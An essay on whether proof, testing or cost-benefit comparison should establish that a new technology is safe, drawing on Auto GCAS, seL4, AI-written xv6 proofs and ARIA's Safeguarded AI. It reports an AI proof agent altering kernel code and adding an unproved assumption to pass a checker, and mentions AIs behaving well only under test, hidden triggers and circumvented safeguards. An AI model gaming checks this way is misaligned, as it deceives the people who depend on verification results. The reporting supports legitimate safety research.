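# Proof, testing or cost-benefit comparison: what should count as showing that a new technology is safe?

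## What it means to claim that a new technology is safe

Before an airliner carries passengers, a drug reaches pharmacies or a car drives itself on public roads, somebody has to judge that it is safe enough. Engineers, regulators and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that judgement should rest on mathematical proof, testing or a comparison of costs and benefits. The choice affects which technologies people get, how soon, and who bears the risk if the judgement is wrong.

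### A system that takes the controls

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. These accidents, called controlled flight into terrain, accounted for 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The US Air Force tried six warning systems on the aircraft, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots cannot respond to a warning, and pilots who heard too many early warnings ignored them or switched the system off. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) instead takes control of the aircraft. It compares the predicted flight path with a stored terrain map and intervenes only when less than a second remains to react. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

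Someone had to decide whether to let software do that.

Proof would mean formal verification, a mathematical demonstration that the system, as modelled, meets a written requirement. Auto GCAS is a fairly good candidate for this. Its requirement might be that whenever the current path leads into the terrain, the recovery starts early enough to clear it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as a "white-box" monitor, one whose workings engineers can inspect, watching over a "black-box" controller, here the human pilot. The proof can therefore focus on the monitor without having to verify the pilot's decisions. It would still depend on an accurate map, an accurate satellite position and an aircraft that responds to its controls as the equations predict.

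A tester would ask for dives towards the ground, and the programme flew many of them. *NASA Pioneers Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports more than 556 test manoeuvres on 49 flights in 1997 and 1998. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a later campaign added 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. The tester would also want to know whether those dives resembled the ones that kill pilots, and how often the system pulled up when nothing was wrong.

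A cost-benefit analyst assessing a system that automatically pulls a jet up would start with the accidents it is meant to prevent. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such F-16 accidents, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004. The analyst would weigh the lives and aircraft the system might save against its price, the missions it would spoil and any crashes it would cause. Such crashes are a real risk because an automatic pull-up can put a jet on a collision course with another aircraft.

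### Hazard, risk and failure rate

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. In *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases* (2010), the computer scientist Rushby gives the example of a village whose only space for a soccer field is at the edge of a cliff. The village can eliminate the hazard by bulldozing the cliff, or it can put up a fence. If it chooses the fence, it has to decide how many players the fence must stop, of what weight and at what speed, and whether it must stop them always or only probably. The fence may also introduce hazards of its own, for instance if the supplier delivers barbed wire.

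Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and analysts often multiply the two. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) gives the example of 200 divers who each face a 0.1 percent chance of death, which makes 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 expected deaths. Analysts can add up these products across every kind of accident that a technology might cause, but the total no longer shows how probable or severe each accident is. A 1-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1-in-10 chance that 10 people die both come to one expected death, yet advocates of precaution would work harder to prevent the accident that kills 1,000.

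A failure rate is how often a system fails dangerously per hour, mile or use. Auto GCAS has at least two failure rates, one for missing recoveries that the pilot needed and one for performing recoveries that the pilot did not need. A failure rate does not include severity, so it measures risk only when combined with the consequences of each failure. For civil airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets lower limits on the rates of more severe failures. The limit is about once in 100,000 flight hours for a failure that causes passengers physical distress, and about once in 10 million for one that seriously injures or kills a small number of people. For a catastrophic failure, which means two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion.

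### Three senses of "safe"

In its absolute sense, "safe" means that no harm will come. ISO/IEC treat this as a common misunderstanding and advise people who draft standards to avoid the word where they can, writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". William Lowrance, in a book on acceptable risk quoted in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*, argued that safety can only be a matter of degree because nothing is free of risk. Absolute claims can still hold for particular hazards. Removing a cliff rules out falls from it, and a proof can establish that a modelled system never does one particular thing, but neither rules out every hazard.

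Regulators usually mean something else: that the risk lies below a threshold. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and the international civil aviation definition in Transportstyrelsen's *Hazard vs risk*, a document from the Swedish transport agency, likewise requires an "acceptable level". Everything then depends on where the threshold comes from. One in a billion may look like a constant of nature, but people arrived at it by combining accident statistics with a target and an assumption. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains the derivation, aircraft systems were behind about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. The objective was to do better, at fewer than one. A large aircraft was taken to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and so

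$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour for each condition.}$$

The European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, contains the same equal split. The figure of 100 is a round guess, and the accident statistics did not require a target of one accident rather than two.

In the comparative sense, a technology is safe if it is safer than the alternative, which may be an older technology or nothing at all. This is close to everyday English, in which people frequently use "safe" in comparative form, according to a study by Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015; abstract on barfblog). Their finding counts against an all-or-nothing reading of the word.

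Whether a system counts as safe depends on the standard used. Suppose that a device causes one fatal crash per million flight hours and prevents a type of fatal crash that now happens ten times per million. The device is not absolutely safe, and its crash rate is a thousand times the airliner limit for catastrophic failures. Yet it cuts the combined rate of the two kinds of crash by 90 percent. A comparison like this still has to specify whose risk it counts. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that specialists at a seminar on driverless cars and similar machines doubted that a statistical average would be enough, partly because a better average can hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another.

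### Why safety is hard to observe

Evidence that a technology is safe consists mostly of failures that don't happen. A system that fails once a century will usually get through a month without a crash, but so will a system that fails once a year, so one such month does little to distinguish them. Uneventful months add up to a track record for a mature technology, but a new technology has no such record, almost by definition. The FAA calls a system "conventional" when its function, its technical means and its intended use all closely resemble those of approved systems in common use. The further a system departs from that description, the weaker past failure counts become as evidence of its safety.

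Hansson gives the example of estimating how often an airbag fails to release by collecting statistics from collisions involving that make of car. There are no such statistics for a model that has not yet gone on sale, and its predecessor's figures help only if the design has barely changed. Otherwise, the estimate depends on expert opinion about how often the new part will fail, which deserves much less confidence than a count. Even decades of use may provide no statistics on the rarest accidents. Most types of nuclear reactor, for example, have never had a severe accident.

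When engineers cannot count accidents, they can try to calculate the probability of one by listing the chains of events that would cause it and multiplying the probabilities along each chain. Suppose an accident requires two valves to fail, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing per year. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000, but this is correct only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance crew or one overheated room can disable both valves. Engineers also cannot be sure they have listed every chain. Hansson still recommends the exercise as a way to find weak points, but rejects the idea that it yields the total risk.

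Some of the evidence about a technology's safety emerges only after the decision to introduce it. Before airbags became common around 1990, safety engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. Inflating airbags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Engineers reduced those injuries by studying real accidents in cars that already had airbags.

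### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Arguments about safety often confuse two questions: how probable the harm is, and how much risk people should accept. ISO/IEC separate risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, from risk evaluation, which determines whether that risk exceeds what is tolerable. An estimate can be factually wrong, but the tolerable level depends on what ISO/IEC call "the current values of society", and they expect people to review it as technology improves. Specialists at a seminar summarised by Troubitsyna and colleagues noted that passengers on early steam railways tolerated far higher risks than people do now.

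Even a perfect estimate of a risk would not settle whether the risk is acceptable. Hansson gives the example of someone who creates a danger to earn a fortune. It makes a moral difference whether that person bears the danger or imposes it on somebody else, even though the size of the risk is the same either way.

Proof and testing help estimate risk. A theorem about when Auto GCAS begins its recovery, or a log of 1,600 recoveries, is evidence about how often the jet will hit the ground, but neither settles how many needless pull-ups a squadron should tolerate in exchange for fewer crashes. Cost-benefit comparison addresses that trade-off, but it needs probabilities, which usually come from proofs and tests. The three standards are therefore only partly rivals. Someone could consistently want a proof for the software's logic, flight tests for the sensors and a cost-benefit comparison for the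 decision to install the system.

Regulators combine these approaches in practice. The FAA treats a calculated failure rate below one in a billion as some evidence that a design complies, though not necessarily enough, and asks for engineering judgement along with it. It also requires designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however improbable, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic.

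Proof, testing and cost-benefit comparison still conflict because estimates are uncertain. Somebody has to decide how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on it, and that depends on which mistake would be worse.

### False approval and false rejection

| | The technology would do more good than harm | The technology would do more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt it** | Correct approval: the system pulls up pilots who would have died | False approval: the system causes more crashes than it prevents |
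| **Refuse or delay it** | False rejection: pilots go on dying in crashes that the system would have prevented | Correct rejection: the dangerous system stays on the ground |

With the same evidence, a stricter standard reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Only better evidence reduces both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if mechanics suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, it is better to delay the flight and find a sound engine than to take off with a bad one. That choice is easy because a delay does so little harm. The choice is harder for chemicals. Scientists normally guard against announcing an effect that does not exist, so a regulator who waits for full scientific proof that a substance is harmful will leave some harmful substances on sale, while one who demands equally full proof of harmlessness will keep useful substances off the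 market.

False approvals are much easier to see than false rejections because they leave wreckage, an inquiry and a record of who approved the technology. The victims of a false rejection die from familiar causes. An F-16 accident report will list disorientation as the cause, and hardly ever the absence of software that the Air Force had not yet installed. Auto GCAS is unusual because some of the deaths it might have prevented were later identified. Two F-16 pilots flew into the ground in the last two months of 2014, just as the Air Force was beginning to install the system. A pilot whom it saved soon afterwards wrote to its developers that he had known both of them and that earlier installation might have prevented their deaths, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, credits it with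 saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

Not all the earlier deaths can fairly be blamed on false rejection. Work on the idea began in the mid-1980s, but serious efforts to build an operational version started only in 2007, and pilots would probably have switched off a system that irritated them, as they did with earlier warnings. Some of the delay improved the product, but nobody can tell from the record how much of it did.

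Usually nobody can even point to a pilot who was saved. A successor system, which would also prevent mid-air collisions, passed flight tests in 2017 but then stalled because there was no suitable data link between aircraft. According to AFRL, the US Defense Department projected that the system would save eight pilots, 18 aircraft and $2.2 billion by 2040, but nobody can say which eight pilots those would be.

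Rejecting a technology can also prevent the research that would show the rejection was a mistake. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning scientists not to produce "polywater", a supposed form of water, because it might convert all the ordinary water on Earth into polywater. Further experiments soon showed that polywater does not exist. Hansson points out that if everyone had heeded the warning, nobody would have run those experiments, and people might still be afraid of polywater.

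### Four positions and three disagreements

Advocates of provable guarantees hold that where failure would be catastrophic, developers should prove that the system cannot violate its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do. Advocates of testing hold that developers can learn how often a technology fails only by observing it, in trials and then in service. Advocates of cost-benefit comparison hold that no one can call a risk acceptable or unacceptable before weighing it against the harm of going without the technology. Advocates of the safety case want developers to assemble all such evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and want independent reviewers to try to refute that argument.

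These camps disagree about how much a proof about a mathematical model shows about the real world, which the model may describe badly. They also disagree about whether any practical amount of testing can show that a disaster is extremely rare, and about when better evidence is worth waiting for, since existing harms continue in the meantime.

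## The case for provable guarantees

A program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all. Most programs accept far more input than that, and their behaviour can also depend on the timing of events, so testers try a small sample and infer that the program will behave the same way in the remaining cases. A proof can cover all the cases at once, as a proof of Pythagoras's theorem covers every right-angled triangle without anyone measuring them. Advocates of proof therefore demand it where failure would be catastrophic.

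### Why sampling falls short

Engineers can often infer from tests how a physical structure will behave under conditions they haven't tested. A beam that holds 12 tonnes will also hold 11. Software tests don't justify this kind of inference, because one unusual input can trigger code that no similar input reaches. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe an example from xv6, a small teaching operating system that they verified. Its text-search program worked on lines of ordinary length, but a line of 1,023 bytes or more made it stop without warning, so it missed everything further down the file.

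The rarity of such inputs offers some protection if they turn up at random, but none against an attacker who is looking for them. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), makes this argument on the grounds that an attacker needs only one way in that works, so defenders have to secure them all. AI has made the search much easier. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had survived 27 years of expert auditing and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

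Developers can use the same models to find bugs and patch them. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, supports this but doubts it will be enough. Better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, defenders need time to distribute each fix, and nobody knows how many bugs remain. A proof that a program cannot write outside its own memory, for example, rules out every bug of that type, including those nobody has found.

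Ammann's main evidence that provable guarantees work outside the laboratory is HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built formally verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. That result comes from a test with a limited number of attackers and limited time, but it does show that verified software can run a real aircraft.

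### How a proof works

Formal verification needs a model, a specification, a proof and a checker. Suppose a chemical tank has a capacity of 100 litres. Once a second, a controller reads the level. If it is 90 litres or less, the controller opens the inlet valve for that second. Otherwise, it keeps the valve shut. An open valve lets in at most 8 litres per second, and liquid may drain out at any rate.

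The model puts this description into mathematics. If $x$ is the level at the start of a second and $x'$ the level at the end, then

$$x' \le x + 8 \ \text{ if } x \le 90, \qquad x' \le x \ \text{ if } x > 90.$$

The specification is that the level never exceeds 100.

To prove it, the engineer assumes that the tank starts with at most 100 litres and shows that if the level is at most 100 at the start of any second, it is still at most 100 at the end. If the level is 90 or less, the valve may open, and the level rises to at most 90 + 8 = 98. If the level is above 90, the valve stays shut, and the level cannot rise. The tank therefore never overflows, however long it runs and however erratically it drains. Engineers use the term "invariant" for a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step, such as "the level is at most 100".

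A proof checker is a program, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Checking is mechanical even when finding the proof took years of ingenuity, so nobody needs to trust the person or machine that found it.

Suppose that the level sensor can read up to 3 litres low. When the tank holds 93 litres, the sensor may read 90, so the controller opens the valve and the level can reach 101. If the engineer adds this error to the model, the first case of the proof fails, which shows where the design is wrong. Lowering the controller's threshold to 89 litres fixes the design, because 89 + 3 + 8 = 100. But if the engineer leaves the error out of the model, the original proof remains valid and the checker still accepts it, even though the real tank can overflow.

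### seL4

The best-known proof about software that people actually use is for seL4, an operating-system kernel. Proofs about toy controllers are easy, but sceptics had doubted for decades that anyone could produce one for software in real use. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine.

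Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel always follows its specification. They used three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract defines what the kernel does in response to each request from a program, but not how it does it. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself. They proved that each more detailed description allows only behavior that the one above it allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

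About 80 percent of the properties the team proved were about preserving invariants. For instance, the kernel might keep its waiting tasks in a list in which each entry points to the next and the previous one. The invariant is that these pointers always match. Any part of the kernel could overwrite a pointer by mistake, so the team had to prove that the whole kernel preserves the invariant, not just the code that edits the list.

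Such proofs require a lot of labour. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long. That is roughly 27 lines of proof for each line of verified code. The group says the whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 20 person-years to the proof.

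The team also designed the kernel so that it could be proved correct. It ran on a single processor, with interruptions mostly switched off, because it is much harder to prove things about events that happen at the same time. According to the seL4 project's history, the team aimed for a kernel at most 10 percent slower than the fastest of the time, and even with these restrictions seL4 ended up faster than others in its family.

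In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. They later removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the machine code correctly implements the C code, so a faulty compiler can no longer undermine the result. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what.

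### Guaranteed Safe AI

The specification of seL4 concerns events inside a computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, seek comparable guarantees for AI systems whose most important effects occur outside the computer. They propose that each system should come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

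The world model is the main addition. Without one, a developer can prove things about an AI's outputs but not about their consequences. For an AI that designs drugs, the specification might limit how harmful a proposed molecule can be. The verifier then needs a model that predicts harm from the molecule's structure. A perfect model of physics would not be enough, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models by how much safety they would provide. Trained simulators that nobody can inspect are near the bottom. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that someone has proved to be consistent with the laws of physics rank above those.

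Advocates of provable guarantees do not insist on proof in every case. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of that limit that approaches the right answer as the computer does more work. This leaves open how far off the estimate is when someone has to make a decision.

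Uncertainty about the world model weakens even a full proof. Suppose that the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. A system that provably stays safe for $n$ steps in the model then stays safe in reality with probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this comes to 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps but only 37 percent over a million steps. No theorem about the model can supply the value of $\varepsilon$, so it has to come from another source.

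Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot give high confidence in powerful AI. Testers may miss a failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that testers have no practical way to find unless they know what it is. An AI might recognise when it is under test and behave well only then. Even if it doesn't, the test covers conditions that may not last, since powerful AI is likely to create new ones. They accept that adversarial tests, simulations and a better understanding of an AI's internals can strengthen the evidence, but they object to relying on tests without a model that connects them to untested situations.

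They compare this with the history of bridges. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports using theory to predict what will happen under untried loads. It supports proof less strongly, because bridge engineers rely on calculations with generous margins for error, on tests of materials and on inspections, and builders also switched from iron to steel.

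Some proponents of provable guarantees argue that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already must. Society would decide how often accidents of a given size may happen, ideally through collective deliberation. Under this rule, a system without adequate evidence would stay out of use even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

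Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a more uncertain model gives a weaker guarantee. The model also doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow for a range of human behaviour, with the proof having to show safety in every case, much as the tank proof allowed the liquid to drain at any rate.

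They also argue that an AI that can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict the results of its actions, which suggests that accurate models are possible. But the AI's predictions might come from a model that no human can understand, and they expect a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility in models of human behaviour. Their most persuasive reply is that every method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down. This makes the assumptions easier to criticise, though they may still be false.

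### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, the most practical objection to proof was the amount of work it involved. Verifying seL4 was laborious even though it is tiny by the standards of modern software, and other projects also took a lot of work. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports that CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and required a proof eight times as long as the program.

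AI is changing how proofs are written. In 2026 AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs that solved major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Proofs about software are seldom as deep, but they are long and tedious and depend on the details of a particular project, so it was not obvious that skill at mathematical proofs would carry over to them. As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* described language models failing on a typical seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

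Other results were more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained a model, small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers, on the reasoning behind existing seL4 proofs. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems held back from its training. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06 percent, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. In a benchmark that ARIA cites, general-purpose models received more than 12,000 specifications and had to write both the program and the proof. They succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in one verification language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third.

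By July, researchers were giving whole theorems to ordinary coding tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI programming agent, wrote complete proofs without special training in theorem proving.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich went furthest, with xv6. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, close to the size of seL4, but it runs on several processors, which the seL4 team had avoided in 2009. The two researchers directed many Claude Code agents in parallel. After 102 days they had a proof of about 1.6 million lines. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million of these, and other tools generated the rest. The surviving records, which lack about 9 percent of the sessions, contain 6,058 human instructions with a median length of 13 words.

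Two people working for 102 days is less than seven person-months, whereas the seL4 proof took some 20 person-years. The saving in human labour is very large, even though the comparison somewhat overstates AI's contribution. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who could build on an existing logic and an existing model of the processor, while the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods. The agents also ran for more than 2,000 hours and were poor at choosing the concepts around which to organise a proof. When they worked directly with the raw contents of the disk, for example, their specifications became unmanageable until the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead.

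AI also makes it easier to keep a proof up to date. The xv6 proof covers the exact machine code the computer runs, so any change to the source code can break steps throughout the proof. After each change, an AI agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

The project found ten bugs in the kernel, in addition to the one in the search program. Testing had missed one of the kernel bugs because developers had run xv6 only on a software emulator, which started up with a certain memory feature switched on. Under the processor's official specification, the feature starts switched off, and xv6 could not handle that. The proof exposed the bug because it was about the processor as specified, whereas more runs on the emulator never would have.

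Using AI to write proofs introduces a risk, because an AI told to get a program past a checker may find it easier to cheat. One of the xv6 agents, stuck on a function that contained a bug, altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich guard against this by having the checker list every assumption behind the final theorem.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also treats the verification tools as untrusted. Many of these tools rely on solvers, large programs that search for answers to logical problems and may contain bugs that an AI could exploit. The researchers had AI agents build small, verified programs that check a solver's answers, so that a wrong answer cannot count as a success. One of these checkers is as fast as the fastest unverified equivalent. The researchers conclude that people should now focus their attention on the specifications.

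To know what the xv6 project's main theorem means, a reader would have to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and more than 21,000 lines that describe the processor. Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of proof.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of the ideas set out by Dalrymple and colleagues is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA. Dalrymple launched it in 2024, and Ammann, a co-author of the paper, now directs it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes before it takes effect.

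The plan has changed a good deal. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for the programme because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon (ARIA, 2025). It moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

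The public page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent team spends a week trying to break it. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

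Cybersecurity suits proof unusually well. An attack over a network consists of bits arriving at a machine, so engineers can in principle describe every possible attack of this kind without having to model weather, patients or voters. ARIA still hopes to extend its work to electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. But success in its current projects would mostly show that proofs work for software, and would be only indirect evidence for the more ambitious claim that developers can guarantee what an AI does to the outside world.

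### What a guarantee assumes

Advocates of proof admit that every guarantee depends on assumptions. In the paper that announced seL4, Klein and colleagues wrote that "verification can never be absolute". ARIA warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete and that real attackers may use routes that nobody considered. Its claims about proof do not cover deception of staff, badly configured systems or tampering with suppliers, and it estimates that attacks on code alone account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified, includes a study of defects that survived proof.

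A theorem can also be true but much weaker than it sounds. The main xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print on the screen, but a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich addressed this by running xv6 and seeing that it responded.

Another gap was harder to notice. The two researchers wanted to prove that files survive a power failure, and for a time they had a theorem that seemed to show this. But the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every restart, so it established nothing about saved files. The checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the theorem as stated. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether any work remained unfinished. They then had to prove the intended theorem.

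The hardware model also needed checking. When part of the proof failed, it revealed an error in the official model of the processor. To look for other errors, the researchers ran short programs on an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulation of another processor, and proved that their model could reproduce each result they observed. They acknowledge that these tests are "not a proof that considers all possible cases".

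## The case for tests and track records

In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while using a candle to look for leaks. A year earlier, the US government's Reactor Safety Study had examined how a major reactor accident could happen. The sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) point out in *Society as a laboratory* that the study had not considered burning cable insulation as a possible cause. After the fire, engineers simulated the plants' electrical safety systems with this kind of accident in mind and found unexpected defects in almost every American reactor. A proof that relied on the study's list of causes would also have missed these defects.

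Advocates of testing think such surprises are normal, because some hazards that nobody thought to model are discovered only in trials or, worse, in service. Farmers had used the insecticide DDT for years before scientists worked out that it built up in body fat, passed from mothers to newborn children and accumulated in groundwater. These effects depend on how the chemical interacts with animals, soil and water over long periods, and a laboratory can reproduce little of that.

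The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the argument in its boldest form four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. "Without error there is no learning," Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error*. On this view, a technology becomes safe as people use it, find its faults and correct them. The steam engine would never have come into lasting use if people had demanded guarantees in advance, and if people stop using a technology early, its remaining faults stay uncorrected. Wildavsky and Wildavsky add in *Risk and Safety* that preventing a harm in advance requires knowing what it will be, how likely it is and which remedy won't make matters worse, and often nobody knows these things.

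Wildavsky accepted some limits on trial and error. He would have guarded in advance against the most likely and most dangerous accidents, and would have limited nuclear power if it had threatened to dominate the energy supply. His argument works best when people can recover from an error.

Advocates of testing also point out that many useful technologies were shown to work before anyone could explain them. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, though researchers cannot fully explain why it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher London (2019) objects to the claim that a medical AI must be explainable as well as accurate to be trusted, because medicine has never held its other treatments to that standard. Critics reply that doctors who cannot explain a decision show patients less respect, which may be true but is a separate concern from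 whether the treatment is safe.

### Three divided by n

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has just seen $n$ clean trials can ask how large $p$ could be before such a run would become a surprise, conventionally one with a probability of 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

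Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a technology goes through n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at that level of confidence. The bound is about 1 in 100 after 300 trials without a failure, and about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. For 99 percent confidence, it is about 4.6/n.

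A system that fails once in 100 uses has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of passing 300 trials, while one that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74 percent chance. Passing all 300 trials is therefore decent evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but hardly any evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons when many were reporting keyhole operations without any deaths. A surgeon who has done 50 such operations can claim only that the risk of death is below about 6 percent. The same arithmetic applies when AI developers test whether prompts can elicit harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still give one for every 174 prompts. The largest of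 the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the upper limit to 1 in 701. At that rate, a million similar prompts would produce about 1,400 harmful answers.

The bound is an upper limit on the risk, and people go wrong when they use it as an estimate. Suppose surgeons have carried out 100 new operations with no deaths and 100 old ones with two. Comparing the new operation's bound of 3 percent with the old one's observed death rate of 2 percent would make the operation without deaths look more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and notes that combining several of these bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

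Testers can also estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure they have not yet seen. If 1,000 trials reveal five kinds of failure that each occurred only once, there are probably more kinds to come, and a standard estimate of the chance that the next trial reveals a new one is 5 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same count to develop an upper bound on that chance that stays valid whenever the testers decide to stop. The bound does not cover failures that the trials had no chance of revealing, such as one that only a candle would cause when no trial used a candle.

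### Independence and representativeness

All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the system does not change. A tester who runs 30 scenarios 1,000 times each has 30,000 results. But if the system always reacts the same way to a given scenario, the repeats add no information. The results then count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000.

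A very long run without failures can make a cautious assessor suspicious, because a mediocre system whose successes come in long streaks could produce one, just as a highly reliable system would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that under some pessimistic starting beliefs about streaks, confidence should eventually fall as the failure-free run continues.

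Representativeness is how closely test conditions match real use in the ways that matter. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the operating record. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches on this mode, which the developer's operating records will normally leave out. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the record.

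The people who built a system may not know which conditions matter. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals and that it had tried to avoid this. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

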